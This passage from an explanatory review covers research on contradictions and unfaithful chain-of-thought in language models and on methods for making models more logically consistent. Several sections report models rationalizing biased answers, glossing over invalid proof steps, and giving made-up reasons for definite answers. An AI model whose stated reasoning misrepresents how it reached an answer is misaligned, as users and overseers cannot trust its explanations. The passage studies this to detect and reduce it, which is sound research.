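This rule excludes some question pairs that a count of contradictions would include. A model that always answers No to one question and answers No half the time to the other contradicts itself in half of its paired answers, and the pair can qualify. A model that guesses evenly on both questions contradicts itself just as often, but the pair will rarely qualify because the model is about equally accurate on both.

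| Model | Flagged pairs (%) | Model | Flagged pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | 0.25 |
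| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04 |

Chance could produce some of these pairs. If a model guessed on every question and said No 55% of the time, about 5.5% of its pairs would qualify. Two checks suggest that chance is not the main source. With only five answers per question, the rate expected from guessing would nearly double, but the real models' rates changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. The researchers also collected 100 answers per question from eight models with low rates, and on average 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

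Ambiguous questions cast more doubt on the low rates than on the high ones. One researcher judged 2% of a sample of pairs to be ambiguous even after filtering. Nine of the 16 rates in the table are below 2%, so ambiguity could in principle account for every flagged pair in those rows, but it can't account for GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49%. To remove one source of confusion, the team also compared only places that lie almost directly north–south or east–west of each other. GPT-4o-mini's rate was still 9.06%, while the rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were zero.

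### What reasoning models do differently

Models trained to reason at length before answering had lower rates than comparable models without that training. DeepSeek R1's rate was less than a third of DeepSeek V3's, and letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet think first reduced its rate from 1.84% to 0.04%.

More thinking did not always help. Raising Claude's thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens increased flagged pairs from 2 to about 12. With the lower limit, Claude gave no clear Yes or No at least once on 27.1% of questions, often responding that it lacked information. With the higher limit, this fell to 6.5%, and in some cases the output included made-up reasons for a definite answer. Claude's very low rate therefore came partly from not answering. Similarly, ChatGPT-4o's rate fell from 0.49% to 0.06% when the prompt allowed "N/A" as an answer.

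The newest models in this comparison date from spring 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The team also left out OpenAI's reasoning models because OpenAI does not publish their full reasoning.

Unfaithful reasoning can also accompany a correct answer. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition, and looked for correct answers that rested on an illogical step the model never acknowledged. One problem was to find the whole numbers *n* for which an equation has positive integer solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single combination for *n* = 2, found that it failed, and then claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. In a fresh conversation, the same model judged this step invalid. Reasoning models also took such shortcuts, though less often than ordinary models from the same three developers.

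### Biased answers or different recollections?

A model could argue for No twice without rationalizing. For example, it might recall a film's release date as 1994 when answering one question and 1998 when answering the other. If each answer followed from the date it recalled, both arguments would be faithful even though they conflict. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they have not established the direction of causality, but they give three reasons for favouring rationalization as the explanation.

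One reason is that the flagged pairs lean the same way across a whole type of question, whereas random errors of recall would push a model towards Yes about as often as towards No. But errors of recall can be systematic too. If a model tended to recall an earlier date for whichever film the question named first, it would answer No to "Was X released later than Y?" in either order, and Yes to "Was X released earlier than Y?" in either order. A plain bias towards No would instead produce No to all four questions. The evidence is mixed. For some properties the models leaned the same way on both comparisons, but in general the lean depended on which comparison the question used.

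The second reason is that models sometimes changed the argument but not the facts, as in the Ajay River example. Across the models with enough flagged pairs to analyse, a median of 18% of pairs showed a change of argument with no conflict in the stated facts. Different recollections can't explain those pairs. In a median of 52% of pairs, only the facts changed. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect motivated selection there too, because the models stated the correct value in answer to one question and a wrong value in answer to the other. This is weak evidence, because the selection rule already requires the model to be right much more often on one question than on the other. Anything that changes which facts the model states would produce the same pattern. Another language model sorted the pairs into these categories, and it agreed only moderately with other judgements on such fine distinctions.

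The third reason comes from a model's internal vectors. The team trained linear probes on vectors from Llama 3.3 70B, taken before it had written any reasoning, to predict how often it says Yes to each type of question. The best probe explained 67% of the variation between types. It used the vector at a colon, and the only colon in the standard prompt comes after the topic and before the question. The model can't have chosen an answer at that point, so the probe seems to detect a tendency associated with the topic. The 67% is probably somewhat inflated. The team tested each probe on a property it had not seen in training, but 18 of the 29 properties are latitudes or longitudes of different kinds of place, so the training data still included very similar questions.

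Together, these results make it likely that a bias towards Yes or No causes some contradictions, especially in models that contradict themselves often. They don't show that the bias caused any particular answer. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest strengthening or weakening the direction that the probe found to see whether contradictions become more or less common.

### Finding a wrong step from the computation behind it

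If a model's written reasoning can mislead, researchers can instead examine the computation that produced each step. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, using a four-stage method called *Circuit-based Reasoning Verification* (CRV).

**Replace the MLP layers.** Each MLP layer gives way to a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates what the layer does to its input $x$:

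$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Only 128 of the 131,072 feature strengths $f_i$ can be above zero at once, which makes it feasible to ask what each active feature represents.

Software builds an attribution graph for each written step by working backwards from the model's most likely next tokens to find what influenced them. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. Each link has a weight that estimates how strongly one node influenced another.

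The software keeps the nodes and links that account for most of the influence on the output, typically 80%. It then describes this smaller graph with numbers that include how many features are active, how strong they are, which layers they are in, how densely they are connected, and how certain the model is of its next token.

**Train a classifier.** A standard machine-learning method learns from labelled steps to predict from these numbers whether a step is right or wrong.

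Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and not True", arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They scored it by *AUROC*, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is given here as a percentage, so guessing scores 50. The ten baselines used either the model's output probabilities or its internal vectors.

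| Classifier trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best baseline | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

CRV beat every baseline when Zhao and colleagues trained and tested it on the same task, but it transferred badly between tasks. The only classifier to beat the best baseline on a task it had not been trained on was the arithmetic one, when tested on Boolean steps. The researchers conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning leave different traces, so a classifier trained on arithmetic can't be relied on to find faulty logic.

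The scores are also far from what a practical checker would need. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, CRV would have to flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 79% in Boolean problems. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps are wrong, so about 97 of every 100 arithmetic steps it flagged would be correct.

The Boolean result depends on an unusual sample of errors. Llama got roughly 3,900 of the 30,000 longer Boolean expressions wrong, and each wrong answer should contain at least one wrong step, but the dataset has only about 250 wrong steps among 126,624. Zhao and colleagues kept a label only if a judge model and a separate automatic check agreed on it, which probably removed most of the errors. CRV's score of 75.9 therefore measures how well it detects the clearest mistakes.

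They normally built the graph at the end of a step, after the model had written the mistake. When they built it just before the step began, the score fell from 92.5 to 86.0 on arithmetic and from 75.9 to 68.7 on Boolean expressions, but barely changed on word problems. Much of the signal is present before the error appears in the text. This early signal could reflect a fault already under way or the difficulty of the next step.

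### Two corrected sums

Zhao and colleagues used the graph to correct two of the model's errors. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied the result by 7 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained a very active feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. In the other case, the model calculated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as −42, and strengthening a multiplication feature led it to the right answer, −41.

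These interventions show that the features affect what the model writes, but they are weaker evidence of why it went wrong. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the next token, so setting a multiplication feature to zero is close to making the word "Multiply" less likely. The cause of the model multiplying too early may lie in previous layers. Two selected successes also can't show how often such a repair would work or how often it would spoil a correct step.

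CRV detects wrong steps, but a wrong step can still be faithful. If the model did multiply too early, its written step accurately described what it computed.

### Judging a single piece of reasoning

Arcuschin and colleagues' rule needs many answers to two questions, but a user usually has one answer with one chain of thought. *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as deciding whether a given chain of thought reflects the model's internal reasoning. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so two experts looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals, or attention only to the option the model chose.

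The experts labelled 1,183 chains of thought from four models:

| | Judged faithful | Judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts judged the reasoning unfaithful for about 23% of the correct answers and 52% of the wrong ones. Reasoning is therefore more likely to be unfaithful when the answer is wrong, but nearly half of the wrong answers came with reasoning that looked faithful.

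The experts agreed closely on the final labels, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. They reached this agreement after discussing disagreements and discarding cases they couldn't resolve, so it is higher than two people would reach independently. Some labels are also debatable. In one example, a model explains that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and concludes that the term was never an abbreviation. The experts marked this as an unexplained reversal, though the conclusion seems to follow from the explanation.

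Shen and colleagues then compared eleven automatic methods with these labels. The table shows results for six of them on questions from LogiQA. *F1* combines the share of unfaithful cases that a method catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| Method (F1) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 35.4 | 37.0 | 26.5 | 25.0 |
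| Insert a mistake and see if the answer changes | 47.9 | 38.3 | 37.0 | 37.5 |
| Cut the reasoning short and see if the answer changes | 48.6 | 40.4 | 34.4 | 43.8 |
| Measure the information each step adds | 51.2 | 42.0 | – | – |
| Have a language model judge each step | 59.4 | 51.2 | 59.0 | 42.5 |
| Have a language model judge the whole | 77.7 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 54.7 |

The methods clearly disagree about which chains are unfaithful, since their scores differ. Many also do poorly compared with the trivial rule of flagging every chain, which would have an F1 of about 50 over the whole collection because about a third of the chains are labeled "unfaithful".

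Shen and colleagues conclude that language-model judges are the best detectors. But the judges and the experts look for the same signs in the text, so their agreement is unsurprising. The second and third methods in the table come closer to testing faithfulness as defined, which is whether the answer depends on the written steps. These methods may score low because they are poor tests, or because the signs people look for are a poor guide to what a model relies on.

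### Measuring which steps matter

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure that dependence throughout a single chain of thought. Their method, *AttriCoT*, divides the prompt and the reasoning into units such as sentences, deletes one unit at a time, and records how much less likely each later unit becomes. It then fits a linear model to the results. In the basic version, without any extra constraint on the fit, the influence of an earlier unit $j$ on a later unit $t$ amounts to

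$$\beta_{j,t} = \frac{1}{|y_t|}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid \text{all earlier units}) - \log P(y_t \mid \text{all earlier units except } j)\Big]$$

where $|y_t|$ is the number of tokens in unit $t$. A score near zero means that the model would have been about as likely to write unit $t$ without unit $j$.

To check the rankings, Wei and colleagues deleted the units that each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the later text fell. On logic puzzles, AttriCoT scored between 174 and 348, depending on the model, where higher is better. Thought Anchors, an earlier method that also hides one sentence at a time, came within 4% of it on all four models. Language models that read the reasoning and ranked the units themselves scored much lower, between 86 and 211. The check uses deletion, so it favours methods based on deletion. Even so, the results suggest that reading a chain of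 thought, as FaithCoT-Bench's experts and judges did, is an unreliable way to tell which steps it depends on.

Like activation patching, deletion can miss the effect of redundant parts. If two sentences give the same information, removing either one may change nothing. A high score doesn't establish faithfulness either. If a model states its conclusion in the first line and then defends it, the later steps will depend heavily on that line, but the text won't show how the model reached the conclusion.

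### What two conflicting arguments prove

When a model's written arguments conclude No on both questions in a pair, at least one must contain a false statement or a step that doesn't follow, whether or not either argument is faithful. Comparing the arguments can often narrow down where the error is. If they contain different release dates for the same film, at least one date is wrong. If they use the same facts, the error must be in a shared fact or in the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore consider written reasoning more useful for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

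Comparing the two arguments doesn't show whether either one produced its answer. A bias towards No, a different recollection or a different standard of comparison can each lead to the same two texts. Arcuschin and colleagues cite Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that many supposed tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other.

Further experiments could separate these causes. Putting the same facts in both prompts should remove a contradiction that comes from recall, but not one that comes from a bias. Deleting the argument and measuring the probability of the final "No", as AttriCoT does, would show whether the answer depended on the argument. Questions like the rain example would make a cleaner test than questions about rivers and films, because the prompt states every fact the model needs. If a model argued for the same answer to "Is it true that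 the ground is wet?" and "Is it false that the ground is wet?", failed recall could not explain the contradiction.

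## Can models be made more consistent without becoming consistently wrong?

Developers can reduce contradictions by changing the model during training or by changing conflicting answers after the model gives them. Both methods can remove a contradiction either by correcting the wrong answer or by changing the right answer to match the wrong one, and a consistency score rises in either case.

### Reconciling answers with a solver

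Repair at answer time needs the model's answers to several related questions, the logical relations between them, and a program that makes the answers fit those relations. Cheng and colleagues describe an early system, BeliefBank, which stored a model's answers and used a *weighted MaxSAT solver* to flip those that clashed with others. Such a solver looks for the permitted combination of truth values that overrides as little of the model's confidence as possible. If we treat the answers as independent, this is the most probable combination that satisfies the constraint $\alpha$:

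$$\hat z = \arg\max_{z \,\models\, \alpha} \prod_i P(z_i)$$

Macaw, for example, answered that a magpie is a bird and that birds have wings, but that a magpie does not have wings. Changing any one of these answers removes the contradiction, so the solver has to choose which to change. Suppose Macaw was 95% confident in its first answer, 90% in its second and 60% in its third. Suppose also that another model answers that a whale is a fish (80%), that fish have gills (95%), and that a whale does not have gills (70%). All of these confidence levels are invented.

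| Answer the solver changes | Probability of the result, magpie | Probability of the result, whale |
|---|---|---|
| First (it is a bird / a fish) | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| Second (birds have wings / fish have gills) | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| Third (it has no wings / no gills) | 34.2% | 22.8% |

The solver changes the third answer in both cases. This corrects Macaw's mistake, but it changes the other model's answer to the false claim that whales have gills. That model's correct answers drop from two out of three to one.

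*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) describes a four-step method that uses a solver on sets of about five questions with the same premises.

1. The model answers "entailed", "contradicted" or "unknown", and translates its answer into a formula. "Entailed" commits it to the statement, "contradicted" commits it to the negation, and "unknown" commits it to nothing.
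2. The solver checks whether the premises and all the commitments so far can be true together.
3. If they can't, the solver finds an *unsatisfiable core*, a group of commitments that already conflict given the premises.
4. The model sees the core and proposes a revision, which the solver accepts if it restores consistency. After two failed attempts, the answer becomes "unknown".

When several revisions would work, the method chooses the one that withdraws the fewest earlier answers, so it usually withdraws the newest one. In the whale example, this would fix the mistake if the model answered "Is a whale a fish?" last, but not if it answered that question first.

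The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Answers right (%) | Sets consistent (%) | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80 | 56 | 1.00 |
| Chain of thought | 84 | 60 | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 86 | 63 | 2.75 |
| Solver check only | 82 | 88 | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85 | 94 | 1.55 |

Repair made many more sets consistent without lowering accuracy below that of direct answers. Voting was slightly more accurate but left over a third of the sets inconsistent.

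A model that always answered "unknown" would be perfectly consistent by this measure. Salla and colleagues reply that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed, but this is hard to reconcile with the check-only version, which replaces conflicting answers with "unknown". In a second test of DeepSeek-R1, that version raised the share of consistent sets from 62% to 92%. It must therefore have changed at least one answer in 30% of the sets, or about 6% of all answers, yet the share of "unknown" answers rose only from 18% to 19%.

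The solver also misses some errors. If the only premise is that Ann or Bob has the key, "Ann has the key" is not entailed, but a model can label it entailed without creating a contradiction. Once the premises and a question are written as formulas, a solver can usually compute the correct answer directly, as Salla and colleagues did to check some of their labels. Repair is therefore most useful when formulas capture only part of the information the model has.

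*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* proposes a repair method that looks for contradictions using natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or conflicts with it. Across 17 models, the method raised the share of consistent sets by an average of 6.6 percentage points and accuracy by 2.8 points. Before repair, 46.7% of the best model's sets were consistent, so on average at least 46% of sets were still inconsistent afterward.

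### Adding consistency to the training loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how bad its answers are. A loss for consistency training usually has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log P(y \mid x)}_{\text{correctness}} + \lambda \, \underbrace{D\big(P(\cdot \mid x),\, P(\cdot \mid x')\big)}_{\text{consistency}}$$

$x$ is a question, $y$ is its correct answer and $x'$ is an equivalent reformulation. $D$ measures how much the model's answer probabilities differ between the two versions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that difference. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a 90% probability on the original rain question and 20% on the contrapositive version. Raising the 20% or lowering the 90% reduces the second term, but only the first term pushes the model toward the correct answer.

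If the correct answer to $x$ is known, so is the answer to the reworded question $x'$, and developers could train on both with the same label. This *data augmentation* fits the definition of consistency in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (2025), which requires a similar probability of the *right* answer under each wording. A separate consistency term adds most when there are no labels, but then it rewards agreement whether or not the answers are correct.

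Yadla's *Enforcing Logical Invariance in Large Language Models via Symmetry Pair Training* applies the penalty to the model's internal representations of the two prompts instead of to its answers. Software generates the pairs by applying five logical rules to problems from two existing datasets. This *contrastive consistency tuning* reduced the contradiction rate in Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B by 19–20 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while preserving overall accuracy.

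Contrastive methods usually do more than pull equivalent prompts together, because a model could satisfy that requirement by representing every prompt identically. A standard loss, *InfoNCE*, also pushes other prompts away:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(h,\,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(h,\,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s(h,\,h_k^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ measures similarity, $h^+$ represents an equivalent prompt, each $h_k^-$ represents a non-equivalent prompt, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss focuses on the closest of these. For logic, the most useful non-equivalent prompts look like the original but have a different answer, such as one that differs only by a "not".

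### Turning rules into a loss

*Neuro-symbolic* methods combine neural networks with formal logic. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) fine-tune models on a set of known facts and logical rules. They argue that using a solver at answer time adds computation and can guarantee consistency only within a single call, so the same statement may come out true in one call and false in the next. Their method needs no solver after training.

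They use the *semantic loss*, which is lower the more probability the model gives to combinations of answers that satisfy a rule. One of their rules is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Only one combination breaks it, namely that a daffodil is a flower but not mortal. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's probabilities for the two statements, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big[1 - p_1(1 - p_2)\big]$$

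If the known facts include that a daffodil is a flower, Calanzone and colleagues can use a stricter version, $-\log(p_1 p_2)$, which requires both statements to be true. The probabilities below are invented.

| What the model believes | $p_1$ (flower) | $p_2$ (mortal) | Rule only | Rule plus known fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| It learns that daffodils are mortal | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
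| It stops believing that daffodils are flowers | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 4.20 |

With the rule alone, giving up the true belief reduces the loss slightly more than learning the missing one does. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017), which introduced the loss, says it captures whether outputs satisfy a constraint "regardless of which output is correct". Adding the known fact makes the false solution by far the worst of the three.

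Calanzone and colleagues report that their models are more consistent than models that rely on external solvers and, when few facts are available, more factual and consistent than models with ordinary fine-tuning. In an earlier version of the work, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), when training included 5–10% of the available facts, the semantic loss did better than ordinary fine-tuning on conclusions the model had not seen. With 75%, ordinary fine-tuning did equally well, because the model could learn most of the conclusions directly.

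### LoGIST: giving the model the logical structure

Liu and colleagues' *LoGIST* gives the model a second description of each problem that doesn't depend on the problem's wording.

First, software converts the problem into a decision diagram, which is the same for all equivalent formulas. The software applies the general rules to the particular people or things in the problem, so "anyone who studies cinema" becomes a statement about Aurora. It also joins all the premises with "and". To order the variables, it starts from the query and works back through the relevant rules and facts.

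Next, a small neural network turns the diagram into a single vector, the *logical embedding*. It passes information from the top of the diagram to the two endpoints, treating 0-branches and 1-branches differently, then combines the information that reaches them. Liu and colleagues train this network with InfoNCE. They treat diagrams of the same shape as equivalent, whatever their subject, and push apart the embeddings of diagrams that are similar in size but different in shape.

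Finally, another small network maps the embedding into the language model's own vector space, and the model receives it at every eighth layer:

$$\tilde H_\ell = H_\ell + \tanh(\alpha_\ell)\, W_\ell \,\mathrm{Attn}(H_\ell,\, h_{\text{logic}})$$

$H_\ell$ contains the vectors at layer $\ell$, $h_{\text{logic}}$ is the embedding, and the learned number $\alpha_\ell$ controls how much of the embedding is added. Every position in the text receives the same addition, because attention weights add up to 1 and there is only one vector to attend to. The paper nevertheless describes this as attention that lets the model use the logic selectively. LoGIST resembles the steering used against content effects, except that the vector differs for each problem and the model is trained to use it.

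Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,500 problems whose rules were all ordinary "if … then" statements, then tested it on rewritten forms it had not seen. They used supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning and two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, that reward only a correct final answer. The table compares the original problems with versions that mix several rewriting rules.

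| Training (all figures in %) | Flip rate, without → with LoGIST | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on mixed rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 19.0 → 15.8 | 68.3 → 69.3 | 63.5 → 65.1 |
| PPO | 30.6 → 13.9 | 71.0 → 70.8 | 61.8 → 64.2 |
| GRPO | 37.1 → 16.6 | 70.2 → 73.0 | 62.7 → 66.8 |

LoGIST more than halved the flip rate for PPO and GRPO, but reduced it by only about 3 points after supervised training, which already produced far fewer flips. Accuracy on unseen forms rose by 1.3 to 5.5 points in all 24 comparisons across two models. Accuracy on the existing benchmarks FOLIO and ProverQA also rose, by 1.0 to 4.2 points.

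Putting the diagram in the prompt as text worked less well. After supervised training, doing so raised the flip rate on mixed rewrites from 19.0% to 21.3%. The contrastive training also matters. Qwen2.5-3B scored 59.5% on mixed rewrites with an untrained diagram network, 62.0% with full LoGIST, and 59.0% with GRPO alone.

### What the embedding encodes

Liu and colleagues also asked how the embedding changes when a problem gains a reasoning step. They compared the embedding of all the rules up to step $n$ with the sum of two others, one for the earlier rules and one for the new rule alone:

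$$\delta^n = h_{\le n} - (h_{<n} + h_n)$$

The differences pointed in nearly the same direction across problems, with an average alignment of 0.91, compared with 0.36 for Llama's own text representations. The paper concludes that the embedding encodes the composition of steps as a linear direction, which helps explain why LoGIST generalises.

A shared direction could simply come from a constant vector present in every embedding, since $\delta^n$ would then always contain minus that vector. Liu and colleagues subtract an average before comparing directions, which would normally remove such a constant, but also most of any genuine shared direction. It is unclear how the alignment stayed so high, and the paper does not specify which differences went into the average. The analysis also describes the added network without showing how Llama uses the embedding.

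Some of LoGIST's gains could come from the diagram giving the model part of the answer. The variable order starts from the query, so the diagram's first test can reveal the answer. In the paper's example, the first test is whether Aurora contributes to film preservation, and "no" leads straight to the endpoint for false. The premises therefore rule out her not contributing, so she must contribute. Giving the model only the result of this first test would show how much the rest of the diagram adds.

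LoGIST also depends on translating English into formulas. When Llama did the translation, with the errors described earlier, the GRPO model's accuracy on mixed rewrites fell only from 66.8% to 65.6%, still above the 62.7% without LoGIST. Liu and colleagues did not report flip rates for this test, although translation errors could raise them. Their templated problems also state most of the information needed to solve them. Cheng and colleagues give an example where a translation leaves out facts that readers take for granted. A solver given "When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge" and "Harry read Walden" cannot conclude that Harry gained knowledge unless someone adds that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book.

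### Agreement on a falsehood

The main objection to all of these methods is that consistency alone rewards a model for repeating a mistake. This follows from arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, if a model's accuracy is $p$ on the originals and $q$ on the rewrites, and its flip rate is $F$, then

$$\text{both wrong} = 1 - \frac{p+q}{2} - \frac{F}{2}$$

If questions have two possible answers and accuracy stays the same, reducing the flip rate by two points adds one point to the share of pairs the model gets right twice and one point to the share it gets wrong twice. Yadla's 19–20 point reduction with accuracy preserved would add about 10 points to each share if its questions had two possible answers.

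Each of Liu and colleagues' questions has three possible answers, so the published averages only set limits on these shares. The limits below assume the flip rates and accuracies come from the same runs.

| Mixed rewrites (%) | Both versions right | Same wrong answer to both |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 51.1–61.8 | 7.6–18.3 |
| PPO with LoGIST | 60.6–64.2 | 21.9–25.6 |
| GRPO | 47.9–62.7 | 0.2–15.0 |
| GRPO with LoGIST | 61.6–66.8 | 16.6–21.8 |

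LoGIST probably increased the share of problems the model got right both times, but it must also have increased the share on which it gave the same wrong answer both times. The model is no less accurate overall, but its remaining mistakes are harder to find, because asking the question in two ways would previously have exposed many of them as contradictions.

One of developers' three main replies to this objection is to keep labelled data in the training mix, as the daffodil example illustrates. But labels protect only the facts they cover, and a rule can still spread a mistake about an unlabelled fact to other facts, as in the whale example.

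Another safeguard is to include questions that reverse the correct answer, which catch a model that always says yes. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, use this idea at answer time by comparing a model's answers about a statement and its negation. But a model that had every fact backwards would also pass this check. Checking implications would catch some of its errors, though no consistency check can rule out a set of false answers that agree with each other, such as that whales are fish and that whales have gills.

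The third reply is to report accuracy alongside consistency. This reveals when a model became consistent by getting worse, but it can miss an increase in repeated mistakes. LoGIST's accuracy mostly rose even as its repeated mistakes became more common. Reporting how often the model gives the same wrong answer to both versions would show the increase.

### Consistency where nobody has an answer key

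None of these replies works well for questions such as whether insects are conscious, because there are no agreed labels. Oesterheld tested whether consistency could stand in for them, in a small preliminary experiment posted on the forum LessWrong. Models rated critiques on philosophical and other conceptual topics, and he compared their ratings of 398 critiques with their ratings of reworded versions. For each pair, he sampled many ratings and calculated

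$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{(\bar x - \bar y)^2 - (s_x^2 + s_y^2)/n}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the average ratings of the two versions, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances over $n$ samples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. The subtraction removes the difference expected from random sampling. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ stops a model from scoring well by giving every critique nearly the same rating, though Oesterheld notes that it also favours models that give many extreme ratings.

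He then checked whether more consistent models were better at ranking the critiques.

| What varied | Number compared | Correlation between inconsistency and ranking error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, without one outlier | 32 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| The model, with the outlier | 33 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Prompt and temperature, GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Prompt and temperature, Claude Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

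The GPT-5 Nano result is the most relevant to training, because developers can choose a prompt for its consistency. But a correlation of 0.24 means that consistency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ranking error. If the relationship is linear, picking the most consistent of 116 prompts would improve ranking by around 0.6 standard deviations on average. Noise in both measures may hide a stronger relationship. Oesterheld didn't train any models on consistency, and training would give a model more opportunity to become consistent without becoming better at philosophy.

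### Comparing the methods

These studies used different models, questions and measures, so their gains can't be ranked. Some also checked for side effects more thoroughly than others.

| Method | Tested beyond its training examples? | Effect on accuracy | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver repair (Salla and colleagues) | No training involved | Up 5 points for DeepSeek-R1 | Model itself unchanged |
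| Repair by language inference (*Logical Consistency Under Pressure*) | No training involved | Up 2.8 points on average | Model itself unchanged |
| Symmetry Pairs (Yadla) | Abstract doesn't mention held-out rules | Preserved | Not mentioned in the abstract |
| Semantic loss (Calanzone and colleagues) | Yes, on other logical constraints | More factual than ordinary fine-tuning when data is scarce | Fluency preserved |
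| LoGIST (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, on four unseen kinds of rewrite | Between −0.9 and +2.8 points on original problems | Not reported |

LoGIST has the clearest evidence on unseen rewrites, though the diagram software detects the equivalence before the language model receives the problem. It lacks a test of general ability, which matters because the training changes the language model as well as adding new parts. Yoon and colleagues tested ALiT, their confidence-based method for negated questions, in this way and found almost no loss of general ability.
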